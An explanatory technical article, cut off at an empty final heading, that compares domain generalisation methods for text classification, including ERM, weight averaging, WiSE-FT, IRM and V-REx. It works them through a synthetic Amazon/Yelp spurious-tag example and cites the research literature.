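# Domain generalisation baselines for text classification and their limits under hidden confounding

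## What domain generalisation asks of a text classifier

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a product review. Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning concerned with classifiers that have to work on a source of text absent from their training data. To see why this is hard, suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on reviews from two platforms, Amazon and Yelp, and most of the Amazon reviews are positive. A classifier that uses the word "Amazon" to predict a positive label will do well on this data. If most Amazon reviews at deployment are negative, the same rule will mislabel most of them.

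*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case. In its illustration, 80% of the Amazon reviews are positive and 80% of the Yelp reviews are negative, perhaps because the platforms sell different things to different people. Together they make a training set that is half positive and half negative, so somebody checking the class balance would see nothing wrong.

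### Domains, and testing inside and outside them

A domain, which many papers call an "environment", is a source or setting with its own data distribution. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as data drawn from one joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the label. The texts themselves can differ between domains, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets. The texts can also look much the same while their relation to the label changes, as happened with the word "Amazon".

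In-distribution testing uses fresh examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples from a different distribution, following the basic definition in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023). Distributions can differ in countless ways, but most studies use a single out-of-distribution test set per task, according to *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025). Its experiments, which include natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), compare scores on several shifted test sets after removing the effect of in-domain accuracy. The remaining correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the pattern changed from model to model. A good score on one shifted test set is therefore evidence about performance under that shift, but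 may reveal little about performance under others.

Wang and colleagues define domain generalisation as training on one or more domains with different joint distributions to find a predictor with the smallest expected loss on a test domain that differs from all of them. Researchers commonly imitate this by holding one source back. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), for example, uses four sentiment datasets and keeps the target dataset out of training entirely. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) set the harder target of minimising the worst-case loss over every domain that could arise, including hypothetical ones. A classifier that relies on the word "Amazon" may do well in a new domain where the word happens to keep its old meaning, but it would still fail the worst-case criterion.

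Neither target is reachable if anything may change between training and test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method without test-domain data has to assume that some statistical regularity carries over from the training domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they pick. That choice accounts for much of the difference between the method families.

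### How adaptation differs

The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes domain generalisation, which allows no target samples during training, from domain adaptation, which also deals with shifts but fits the model to a particular target domain, usually with unlabelled examples from it. A company that collects ten thousand unlabelled reviews from a new platform and retrains its classifier on them is doing adaptation. If it has to ship the classifier before the platform opens, it needs domain generalisation.

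It is easy to use target data by accident. Choosing a learning rate based on the model's score on target data counts as using that data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept results tuned this way as a valid benchmark.

Most research assumes several training domains, according to the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021), because comparing them can show which patterns are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the common practice of mixing and shuffling examples from all domains destroys this information. Domain labels, which record the domain each example came from, are therefore useful input, and some methods cannot run without them.

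### Encoder, representation and fine-tuning

Most of these classifiers have two parts. The first is a pretrained encoder, a neural network such as BERT that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. It turns each input into a vector, called the representation. The second part is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that turns the representation into a label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write the whole predictor as f = w ∘ φ, where φ computes the representation and w is the classifier.

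Training can update only the classifier or the encoder as well. Grunenwald and colleagues take DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, average its word vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, and train only the linear layer, leaving the encoder frozen. Yu and colleagues use BERT and take the vector at a marker at the start of the text. They train one version with a frozen encoder and another with every parameter trainable. Updating the encoder's parameters on labelled data is called fine-tuning. A frozen encoder limits the classifier to the information already in the representation, while fine-tuning can change that information, for better or worse. Both approaches usually train by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average loss.

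### What makes a cue spurious

A spurious cue is a text feature that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label can change at deployment. In the sentence "I like this movie", Yang and colleagues call "like" the feature that should decide the sentiment and "movie" a spurious one.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a pair of label y and attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). This inequality also holds for "like" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier should not ignore, so the paper's procedure needs further filters to avoid labelling such words spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues come closer to the intuition by calling a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their example is a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and then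 fails on a cow at the beach. No amount of data from one domain can settle whether a cue meets this definition, because the definition refers to the future.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether trained models rely on such patterns by editing the pattern out of a text, keeping the meaning, and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. They found that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa, a closely related encoder, on six. They found no reliance on any candidate in their sentiment classifiers, which may be one reason why researchers studying shortcuts in sentiment often insert their own cues.

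Each combination of label and cue defines a group, such as negative reviews tagged "Amazon". Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. It can be very low even when average accuracy is high, because groups where the cue suggests the wrong label are usually small in the training data.

### Causal graphs, confounders and do(x)

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. It helps here because a cue and a label can become correlated for quite different reasons, and Grunenwald and colleagues separate three of them:

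- The label produces the cue. A site might print a badge in the text of every five-star review.
- Another variable influences both. The kind of product may affect where people shop and also how satisfied they are.
- The collection of the data creates the link. A scraper that keeps mostly happy Amazon reviews and unhappy Yelp reviews yields a correlation that need not exist outside the dataset.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. It may be observed or unobserved, as Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022) note in *Domain Generalization*, their survey of causal methods. In text classification, a latent confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both the text and the label. A latent confounded shift occurs when the confounder's distribution, or the way it acts on the text, changes between training and deployment.

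The notation do(x) means that the text is set to x rather than observed. The ordinary prediction p(y | x) estimates what share of reviews that read like x are positive. This estimate depends partly on what the text reveals about its origin. A review that mentions Amazon probably comes from an Amazon shopper, and if those shoppers are mostly content, the estimate goes up. The interventional prediction p(y | do(x)) is the label distribution if someone set the text to x from outside, whoever the shopper was. In Yu and colleagues' causal graph, one arrow runs from the text to the label, and a hidden variable has arrows to both. Applying do(x) deletes the arrow from the hidden variable to the text. This is attractive for domain generalisation because that is the arrow Yu and colleagues allow to change at deployment.

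Yu and colleagues concede that do(x) may be ill-defined for raw text, and it is hard to say what it would mean to rewrite a paragraph without changing its author's opinion. Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text is also a modelling choice. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the text of a book review as a cause of its "helpful" votes, but the genre of a film as a cause of its plot description. For sentiment, one could argue for either direction. Finally, p(y | do(x)) is useful in practice only if it is identifiable, meaning that the observed data distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and a hidden confounder can prevent this.

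### What each family of methods needs

In this field, a "black-box" method changes the loss, the data weights or the model weights without stating which variables cause which. The term does not refer to models that outsiders can reach only through an API. Yu and colleagues use it for the standard methods they compare with their causal one. By this definition, it also fits invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which has a causal motivation but does not require the user to supply a causal graph.

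The families differ in the information they need on top of labelled texts.

| Method family | Extra information | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (ERM) | Nothing extra | Minimises average loss on the pooled data |
| Weight averaging | Nothing extra | Averages the parameters of several versions of a model |
| Reweighting by errors (JTT) | Nothing extra | Gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong |
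| General data augmentation | Nothing extra | Adds altered copies of texts, for instance with synonyms, under the same label |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Domain labels | Seeks a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain |
| Representation alignment (DANN, CORAL, MMD) | Domain labels | Makes representations from different domains follow similar distributions |
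| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | Group labels, or domain labels if each domain counts as a group | Concentrates training on the group with the highest loss |
| Counterfactual editing | A causal assumption about which words carry the label | Adds texts with those words changed and the label flipped |
| Causal fine-tuning | A causal assumption in the form of a graph | Splits the representation into stable and shift-sensitive parts |
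| Proxy methods | A causal assumption and a proxy variable | Use an observed variable that carries information about the latent confounder |

"Nothing extra" means that a method needs no additional information, but every method in the table still relies on assumptions. JTT, for example, works only if the first model's errors fall on examples that contradict the cue. Having a label listed in the second column is not always enough either. IRM doesn't require anyone to name the cue, as Grunenwald and colleagues stress, but the relationship between the cue and the class label has to vary somewhat across the domains.

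Group labels tend to be the hardest requirement to meet. *Attribution-Guided Masking* notes that they are often unavailable in cross-domain work, and someone has to know the cue before anyone can annotate it. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this annotation by having a language model propose patterns as small programs, which then sort the texts into groups.

### A running example

A small artificial example lets us compare the methods. In every domain, half the reviews are positive and half are negative. The classifier uses two features, sentiment words and a platform tag. The sentiment words indicate the correct label in 80% of reviews in each domain; the other 20% might be sarcastic or mixed. The platform tag is either "Amazon" or "Yelp", and it agrees with the label when it is "Amazon" on a positive review or "Yelp" on a negative one. There are two training domains of equal size, A and B, and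 one deployment domain, with no data from it available in training.

| | Training domain A | Training domain B | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words agree with label | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tag agrees with label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Share of positive reviews tagged "Amazon" | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| Share of positive reviews tagged "Yelp" | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| Share of negative reviews tagged "Amazon" | 5% | 10% | 45% |
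| Share of negative reviews tagged "Yelp" | 45% | 40% | 5% |

The last four rows give each group's share of all reviews in the domain. Words and tag are independent given the label, so within the positive reviews, and within the negative ones, misleading words are as common under "Amazon" as under "Yelp".

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies this design under the name "two-bit environments". The label is a fair coin flip, and each of two inputs is a copy of the label, flipped with a set probability. The stable input's flip rate is α and the shifting input's is β, so the example here has α = 0.2 everywhere and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the three domains. The model is an abstraction of Colored MNIST, in which Arjovsky and colleagues tied the colour of handwritten digits to the label. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*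 (2021) uses a text version, the sentiment dataset PunctuatedSST-2, which ends each sentence with an exclamation mark or a full stop according to the same three flip rates.

The table would look the same whether the label produced the tag or a hidden difference between shopper populations influenced both. The words and the tag indicate the same label in 74% of reviews in domain A, 68% in domain B and 26% at deployment. An adaptation method could detect this drop by counting agreement in unlabelled deployment reviews, but a domain generalisation method has to fix its classifier before any of those reviews exist.

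## Fine-tuning, frozen features and weight averaging

A single training domain is enough for the simplest baselines. The most common of them is standard fine-tuning (ERM). Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, write the ERM objective as

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, N for the number of training examples and ℓ for the loss on one labelled example. In classification the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the average by repeatedly drawing a small batch of examples and moving the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets the length of each step. Every example counts equally, whichever domain it came from, and nothing in the formula depends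 on why a word and a label go together.

### The ERM solution of the running example

In the pooled data from domains A and B, the sentiment words agree with the label in 80% of reviews and the platform tag agrees in 85%. Since the two are independent given the label, the best possible predictor adds their log-odds. The words contribute ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the tag contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, each towards the label it indicates. If both indicate "positive", the predictor gives that label a probability of 96%. If they disagree, it gives the tag's label 59%.

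The predicted label therefore always matches the tag. The table compares this predictor with one that ignores the tag. Guessing 50% every time would give an average loss of 0.69.

| | Training loss | Training accuracy | Deployment loss | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tag (the ERM solution) | 0.32 | 85% | 1.22 | 10% |
| Words only | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 80% |

More reviews from A and B would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. Worst-group accuracy is zero even in training, since the ERM solution misclassifies every review with a misleading tag. The outcome is also sensitive to small changes in how often the tag agrees with the label. If they had agreed in 79% of the pooled reviews, the ERM solution would have followed the words whenever the words and tag disagreed, and accuracy at deployment would have been 80%.

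Something similar happens with ordinary words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) finds "spielberg" among the strongly positive words in a linear sentiment classifier. The name "seagal", after an actor known for martial-arts films, has a larger weight than "failure".

Real cues seldom appear in every text, as the tag does here, but a classifier can still come to rely on a rare cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment with film reviews in which certain actors' names appeared only with one label. With such names in 0.3% of the training set, the classifier got 70% of negative test reviews right when they kept their original names, but only 33% when they contained a name tied to positive reviews. At 1%, it misclassified every review whose inserted name contradicted the label. A rare cue barely affects the average loss, but it can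 be the best predictor of the label in the few texts that contain it.

### Frozen encoder or full fine-tuning

Training only a linear layer on a frozen encoder takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but in the running example it learns the same weights, 1.39 and 1.73, if both features can be extracted linearly from the representation. This is because the best predictor is a weighted sum of those two features. Freezing helps only if the cue is harder to extract from the pretrained representation than the genuine signal is, and it hurts if the genuine signal is harder to extract.

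In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that during full fine-tuning, spurious correlations pull the vectors of unrelated words together. "Amazon" might end up near "excellent", for example. They propose regularisers, which add penalties during training, to limit this drift.

There is also a theoretical argument for freezing, recounted by Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*. Full fine-tuning may distort pretrained features in a way that raises accuracy on the training distribution but lowers it elsewhere. A compromise called LP-FT trains the linear layer first and then fine-tunes the whole model.

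The evidence for freezing the encoder depends on which encoder is used. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder scored 85.2% and full fine-tuning scored 86.2%. Averaged across five shifted test sets, the linear classifier scored 72.6% and full fine-tuning 68.6%. Yu and colleagues tested BERT on text with injected cues and found that the frozen version did worse than full fine-tuning at every level of shift. A likely reason is that CLIP's representation already separates the classes well, whereas BERT's sentence vector needs fine-tuning before a linear layer can predict sentiment well from it. We therefore can't assume that the advantage of frozen features on images carries over to text.

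### Stochastic weight averaging

Fine-tuning normally keeps the parameters from a single point in training. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, combines many points from the same run:

1. Train the model as usual, often for about 75% of the planned time.
2. Continue with a learning rate that is either constant and fairly high or moves in cycles, so that the parameters keep moving instead of settling.
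3. Save a checkpoint, a copy of all parameters, after each pass over the training data. With a cyclical rate, save one whenever the rate reaches its minimum.
4. Average the checkpoints parameter by parameter, with equal weights. A running average is enough: w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1), where w is the new checkpoint and n the number already included.

Weight averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. Networks with batch normalisation, which BERT does not use, need one more pass over the data after averaging to recompute their internal statistics. Izmailov and colleagues also show that, when checkpoints are close together, averaging their weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the separate models' outputs.

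Their tests used images from the training distribution. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-164's accuracy improved from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same amount of training. On ImageNet, ten extra training passes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) needed changes for text. In *Improving Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models via Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2022) got better results from a high constant learning rate than from a cyclical one. They saved checkpoints at fixed step intervals, because fine-tuning takes few passes over the data, and on most language-understanding tasks they began averaging halfway through. With DistilRoBERTa, a small six-layer encoder, the average score on seven GLUE tasks rose from 81.3 to 82.2. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.7% on SST-2, the sentiment task, and from 83.5% to 84.3% on MNLI. These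 gains are small but consistent, and all come from in-distribution tests. Lu and colleagues also cite a finding by Kaddour and colleagues that SWA without such changes tends to do worse on language benchmarks than a rival method, and sometimes worse than regular fine-tuning.

In Yu and colleagues' tests on text, SWA lost less accuracy than plain fine-tuning as the injected cue became less reliable, though it still lost a lot. Averaging may have made the classifier better at detecting the sentiment itself, which would help however reliable the cue was.

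### The flat-minima argument

The usual explanation for SWA's gains concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the model's parameters. Small parameter changes hardly raise the training loss around a flat minimum but raise it steeply around a sharp one. The test loss has a similar shape but is shifted slightly, so a model at a sharp training minimum may have a high test loss, while one in the middle of a broad, flat region would still have a low test loss. Izmailov and colleagues observed that SGD tends to stop near the edge of such a region and that averaging moves the solution towards its centre, where the training loss was often slightly higher but the test error was lower.

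This argument applies to test data drawn from the training distribution, where the training and test loss landscapes differ mainly by sampling noise. The shift in the running example is much larger: the tag's ideal weight is +1.73 in training but ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 at deployment. The training minimum would have to be implausibly flat to extend that far. With only two weights to learn, the training loss also has a single minimum. SGD with a constant learning rate moves around this minimum, and averaging the checkpoints gives weights closer to it, and so closer to the solution that relies on the tag.

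Even under less extreme shifts, flatness has been a poor guide to how well BERT generalises. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports 100 fine-tuning runs on MNLI that started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in random factors such as the classifier's initial weights. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores varied widely on HANS, a test set built to catch models that infer entailment from shared words. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) measured sharpness in 50 of these models. Their error rates on one part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. Among CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on shifted data.

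Kaddour and colleagues report a case where flatness does not seem to explain SWA's benefit. On a Python code summarisation task, SWA outperformed the ordinary optimiser even though both solutions were about equally flat by a standard measure of curvature. SWA did worse on most of their language tasks than sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which explicitly lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters. They left out domain generalisation tasks because an earlier study had covered them. That study warned that SWA needs careful tuning on such tasks.

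The 100 BERT runs also suggest a limit to averaging within a run. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that the runs relying on shared words and the runs that generalised better lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss in which a straight line between good solutions crosses no ridge. Izmailov and colleagues stress that SWA stays in the basin where SGD already was. If the same holds for BERT, averaging the checkpoints of a run that settled on the shared-word shortcut will produce another model that uses it.

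### WiSE-FT and the missing classifier

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, averages across a greater distance. It starts from a zero-shot model, one that can already do the task without training on labelled examples for it. CLIP can do this by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picking the closest. WiSE-FT fine-tunes the model as usual and then mixes the old and new parameters:

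θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ denotes the zero-shot parameters, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the target domain.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on the five shifted test sets. Full fine-tuning raised the ImageNet score but lowered the average on the shifted sets. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 scored 86.8% and 76.9%, better than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on each measure. To see why, Wortsman and colleagues examined the simpler case in which only the linear layer changes, so mixing weights is equivalent to mixing outputs. The zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ImageNet images, so the combined prediction tended to follow the model that was more accurate on that kind of image.

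The method requires θ₀ to be a working classifier, and Wortsman and colleagues state that their kind of interpolation is only possible with a model capable of zero-shot inference. BERT does not meet this condition for sentiment because its pretraining produces an encoder without a classifier layer. Someone applying WiSE-FT to BERT has to add that layer, which could be untrained. Another option is to use a model with a trained linear layer as the starting point, as *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) did for image encoders with the same problem.

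The running example shows how much this choice matters. We treat the classifier as two weights, one for the words and one for the tag, and mix each possible starting point equally with the ERM solution.

| Starting classifier | Starting weights (words, tag) | Weights after mixing | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier that ignores the tag | 1.39, 0 | 1.39, 0.87 | 80% |
| Untrained layer with weights near zero | 0, 0 | 0.69, 0.87 | 10% |
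| Linear layer trained on A and B | 1.39, 1.73 | 1.39, 1.73 | 10% |

In the first row, the zero-shot classifier has never learned the tag's link to the label, so mixing reduces the tag's influence until the words determine the prediction. Mixing with an untrained layer shrinks the weights on the tag and the words equally, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. A linear layer trained on A and B has already learned the tag's link to the label. Even in the favourable case, α has to stay below 0.80, but choosing it by accuracy on held-out reviews from A and B will give a higher value, because following the tag is 85% accurate there and following the words only 80%.

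The table leaves out the encoder. Moving a real encoder back towards its pretrained state might weaken a cue that fine-tuning built into the representation, or damage the features the new layer depends on. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with BERT at α = 0.5, WiSE-FT did better than plain fine-tuning under shift with one kind of injected cue and worse with another.

Language models that generate text are better candidates, since they can answer a question about a review's sentiment without a new layer. So far, though, the evidence concerns reasoning rather than whether a classifier loses a spurious cue. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses WiSE-FT to combine early fine-tuning checkpoints, which give more varied answers, with later ones, whose first answers are more often right. On the AIME24 mathematics problems, this raised the chance that at least one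 of several attempts was correct.

Newer variants of the method mostly concern CLIP. *MERGETUNE* (2026) continues training after fine-tuning and obtains its best average on shifted image sets, 62.9%, by adding WiSE-FT's interpolation. In the same comparison, two merging methods that need no training, TIES and DARE, were unstable and lost much of their accuracy under difficult shifts. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) uses validation images from shifted datasets to search for a good way to mix two fine-tuned checkpoints. The resulting model also improved on shifted datasets not used in the search, but for those that were used, the procedure counts as adaptation.

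### Why averaging keeps a shared cue

Freezing, SWA and WiSE-FT do not change the training objective. Freezing the encoder limits which parameters SGD can update, SWA averages weights that SGD visited during training, and WiSE-FT interpolates between the weights of the starting model and the fine-tuned one. In the running example, ignoring the tag raises the average training loss from 0.32 to 0.50, so the gradient pushes the classifier towards the tag under all three methods. Only WiSE-FT can counteract this, and only if the starting model did not learn to use the tag.

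Averaging models' weights can remove a cue that only some of the models learned. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this with BERT on SST-2. They inserted special tokens into part of the training data and set the labels there by a simple rule, such as which token came last. They trained six models, each with a different rule, and averaged their weights. The averaged model performed at about chance on every rule, and its accuracy on ordinary sentences was slightly higher than the individual models'. A single model trained on all six datasets together forgot only a few of the rules.

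When two models had one rule in common, however, the averaged model kept it almost intact. Zaman and colleagues conclude that averaging weakens a cue only if the models do not share it. The checkpoints in SWA come from one run on one dataset, so they will normally share whatever cues are predictive in that dataset.

Zaman and colleagues also tried a more natural case, tweets whose label correlated with the author's gender in one training set and with age in another. They measured bias as the difference in how often the classifier assigned each label to tweets from two groups of authors. For age, bias fell from 0.185 in the biased model to 0.063 after averaging, compared with 0.099 for a model trained on both sets together. For gender, it fell from 0.122 to 0.047, but joint training did better at 0.033. They chose the mixing weights using the bias scores, which requires knowing the authors'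 age and gender.

Zaman and colleagues suggest that product reviews from different platforms could benefit in the same way, since each platform has its own products and customers. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) provides some support for the broader idea, as most methods for merging models fine-tuned on different domains beat the zero-shot model on unseen domains. Whether merging works for a particular cue depends on how the cue behaves across the training domains.

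Weight averaging fails in the running example. A model trained only on domain A gives the tag a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and one trained only on domain B gives it 1.39. Their average is 1.79, still above the 1.39 that both models give to the words, so the merged classifier follows the tag and scores 10% at deployment. The tag's weight differs between the two models while the words' weight is the same, which is a sign that the tag is the less stable feature, but averaging does not use this information.

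## Invariant risk minimisation and its variants

Unlike weight averaging, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the fact that the best weight for the tag differs between domains A and B, while the best weight for the words does not. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. If a feature's link to the label changes between domains, the best use of that feature changes too, so the representation has to drop it.

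### The ideal objective

IRM has an outer and an inner problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower loss than w

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e, φ is the representation and w is the classifier. Without the constraint, the objective would be ERM. The constraint means that retraining the classifier on any single domain, with the representation unchanged, would not reduce the loss in that domain.

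With cross-entropy loss and no restriction on the form of w, the constraint amounts to a condition on the labels. Among texts with the same representation, the share of positive labels has to be the same in every domain. In the running example, a representation that keeps both features gives these shares:

| Sentiment words | Tag | Positive in domain A | Positive in domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Amazon | 97% | 94% |
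| Positive | Yelp | 31% | 50% |
| Negative | Amazon | 69% | 50% |
| Negative | Yelp | 3% | 6% |

The shares differ in every row, so this representation fails the condition. If the representation keeps only the words, the first two rows merge into one, in which 80% of the reviews are positive in both domains. The ideal solution therefore predicts from the words alone. Its training loss is higher than ERM's, but its accuracy is 80% in every domain. A representation that maps every review to the same vector also meets the condition, since half the reviews in each domain are positive. It is ruled out because its loss is even higher.

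This depends on the tag's reliability differing between A and B. If the tag agreed with the label in 90% of reviews in both domains, keeping it would satisfy the constraint, and IRM would give the same solution as ERM, with 10% accuracy at deployment. If the tag were right 85% of the time in both domains while the words were right 80% of the time in A and 75% in B, IRM would keep the tag and drop the words, because its objective takes no account of what a feature means.

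### IRMv1, the practical version

Solving the inner problem again after every change to the encoder is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They base the penalty on the slope of the loss, which is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly. They reject the distance between w and each domain's best classifier because, in a small regression example, it jumps at the solution they want. The jump occurs because a classifier can make up for a nearly absent feature by giving it an enormous weight.

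One loophole remains. Multiplying the representation by a tiny number and w by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by setting w to the number 1.0 permanently and letting φ produce the final score. The resulting objective is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that domain. In the running example, the ERM solution has a derivative of −0.045 in domain A and +0.045 in domain B. Its scores are slightly underconfident in A, where the tag is right 90% of the time, and slightly overconfident in B.

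The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the ERM solution, the words-only solution and an arbitrary compromise between them.

| Weights (words, tag) | Sum of losses | Sum of squared derivatives | Objective at λ = 100 | Objective at λ = 100,000 | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39, 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.0040 | 1.04 | 402 | 10% |
| 1.57, 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.0002 | 0.83 | 22 | 80% |
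| 1.39, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

A moderate λ shrinks the tag's weight without removing it. The squared derivatives are so small that the words-only classifier achieves a lower objective than this compromise only when λ is very large. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code, for a regression task, corresponds to λ = 100,000. As with α in WiSE-FT, choosing λ by accuracy on held-out reviews from A and B would favour reliance on the tag, in this case by selecting a weak penalty.

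A training step for a BERT classifier would go as follows:

1. Draw one batch of reviews from domain A and another from domain B, and keep them apart.
2. Compute a score for each review with the encoder and its final layer, and multiply it by the dummy classifier w = 1.0.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of each review and average it within each domain.
4. Split each domain's batch into halves. For each half, take the derivative of its average loss with respect to w, and multiply the two derivatives together.
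5. Add the two domain losses to λ times the two products, and update φ, here the encoder and its final layer, to lower the total. The dummy w stays at 1.0.

Step 4 uses two halves because a derivative from a small batch is noisy. Squaring that derivative would overstate the penalty on average, whereas multiplying the derivatives from two separate halves lets the noise average out.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour also correlates with the label. ERM scored 17.1% on the test domain and IRMv1 scored 66.9%. A model trained on grey images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0%. IRMv1 thus closed most of the gap between ERM and the grey-image model, but the experiment used a small network, one obvious cue and two training domains that differed in exactly the way IRMv1 needs.

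### V-REx: equal losses instead of equal classifiers

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). Their V-REx objective adds up the domain losses and penalises the variance between them:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · Variance(R¹(f), R²(f), …)

As β grows, the objective provably becomes infinite for any predictor whose losses differ between training domains. In the running example, the ERM solution has a loss of 0.26 in A and 0.38 in B, which gives a variance of 0.0036. The words-only classifier has a loss of 0.50 in both, so its variance is zero. Among classifiers that add up a weight for the words and a weight for the tag, only those with no weight on the tag have equal losses in A and B, so a large β leads to the same answer as ideal IRM.

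The word "extrapolation" comes from a related method. As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains, distributionally robust optimisation guards against the worst weighted average of the training domains, and Krueger and colleagues allow some of the weights to be negative. With non-negative weights, any average of A and B describes a domain where the tag is right 80% to 90% of the time. Weights of −1 on A and 2 on B describe a domain where it is right 70% of the time, and weights of −7 and 8 describe the deployment domain, where it is right 10% of the time. Krueger and colleagues found the variance penalty easier to optimise.

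V-REx's requirement of equal losses across domains differs from IRM's, and a good classifier can fail to meet it. In Arjovsky and colleagues' first example, a regression, X₁ causes Y, and the noise in Y has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₁ with a coefficient of 1 is correct in both domains, but the mean squared error is twice as large in the second, so V-REx penalises it. The same could happen in text classification if one platform's reviews were shorter and had fewer sentiment words. However, *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* reports that V-REx's creators argue it copes with some changes in the mix of inputs where IRM can easily fail.

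Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx also lacked a theoretical justification. They penalised the square root of the variance instead, and provided an analysis and a rule for choosing the penalty's strength. The variance becomes negligible when losses are nearly equal, while its square root shrinks more slowly. In the running example, a strength of about 14 is enough to remove the tag completely with the square root, whereas V-REx leaves a little weight on it at any finite strength.

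### Too few domains

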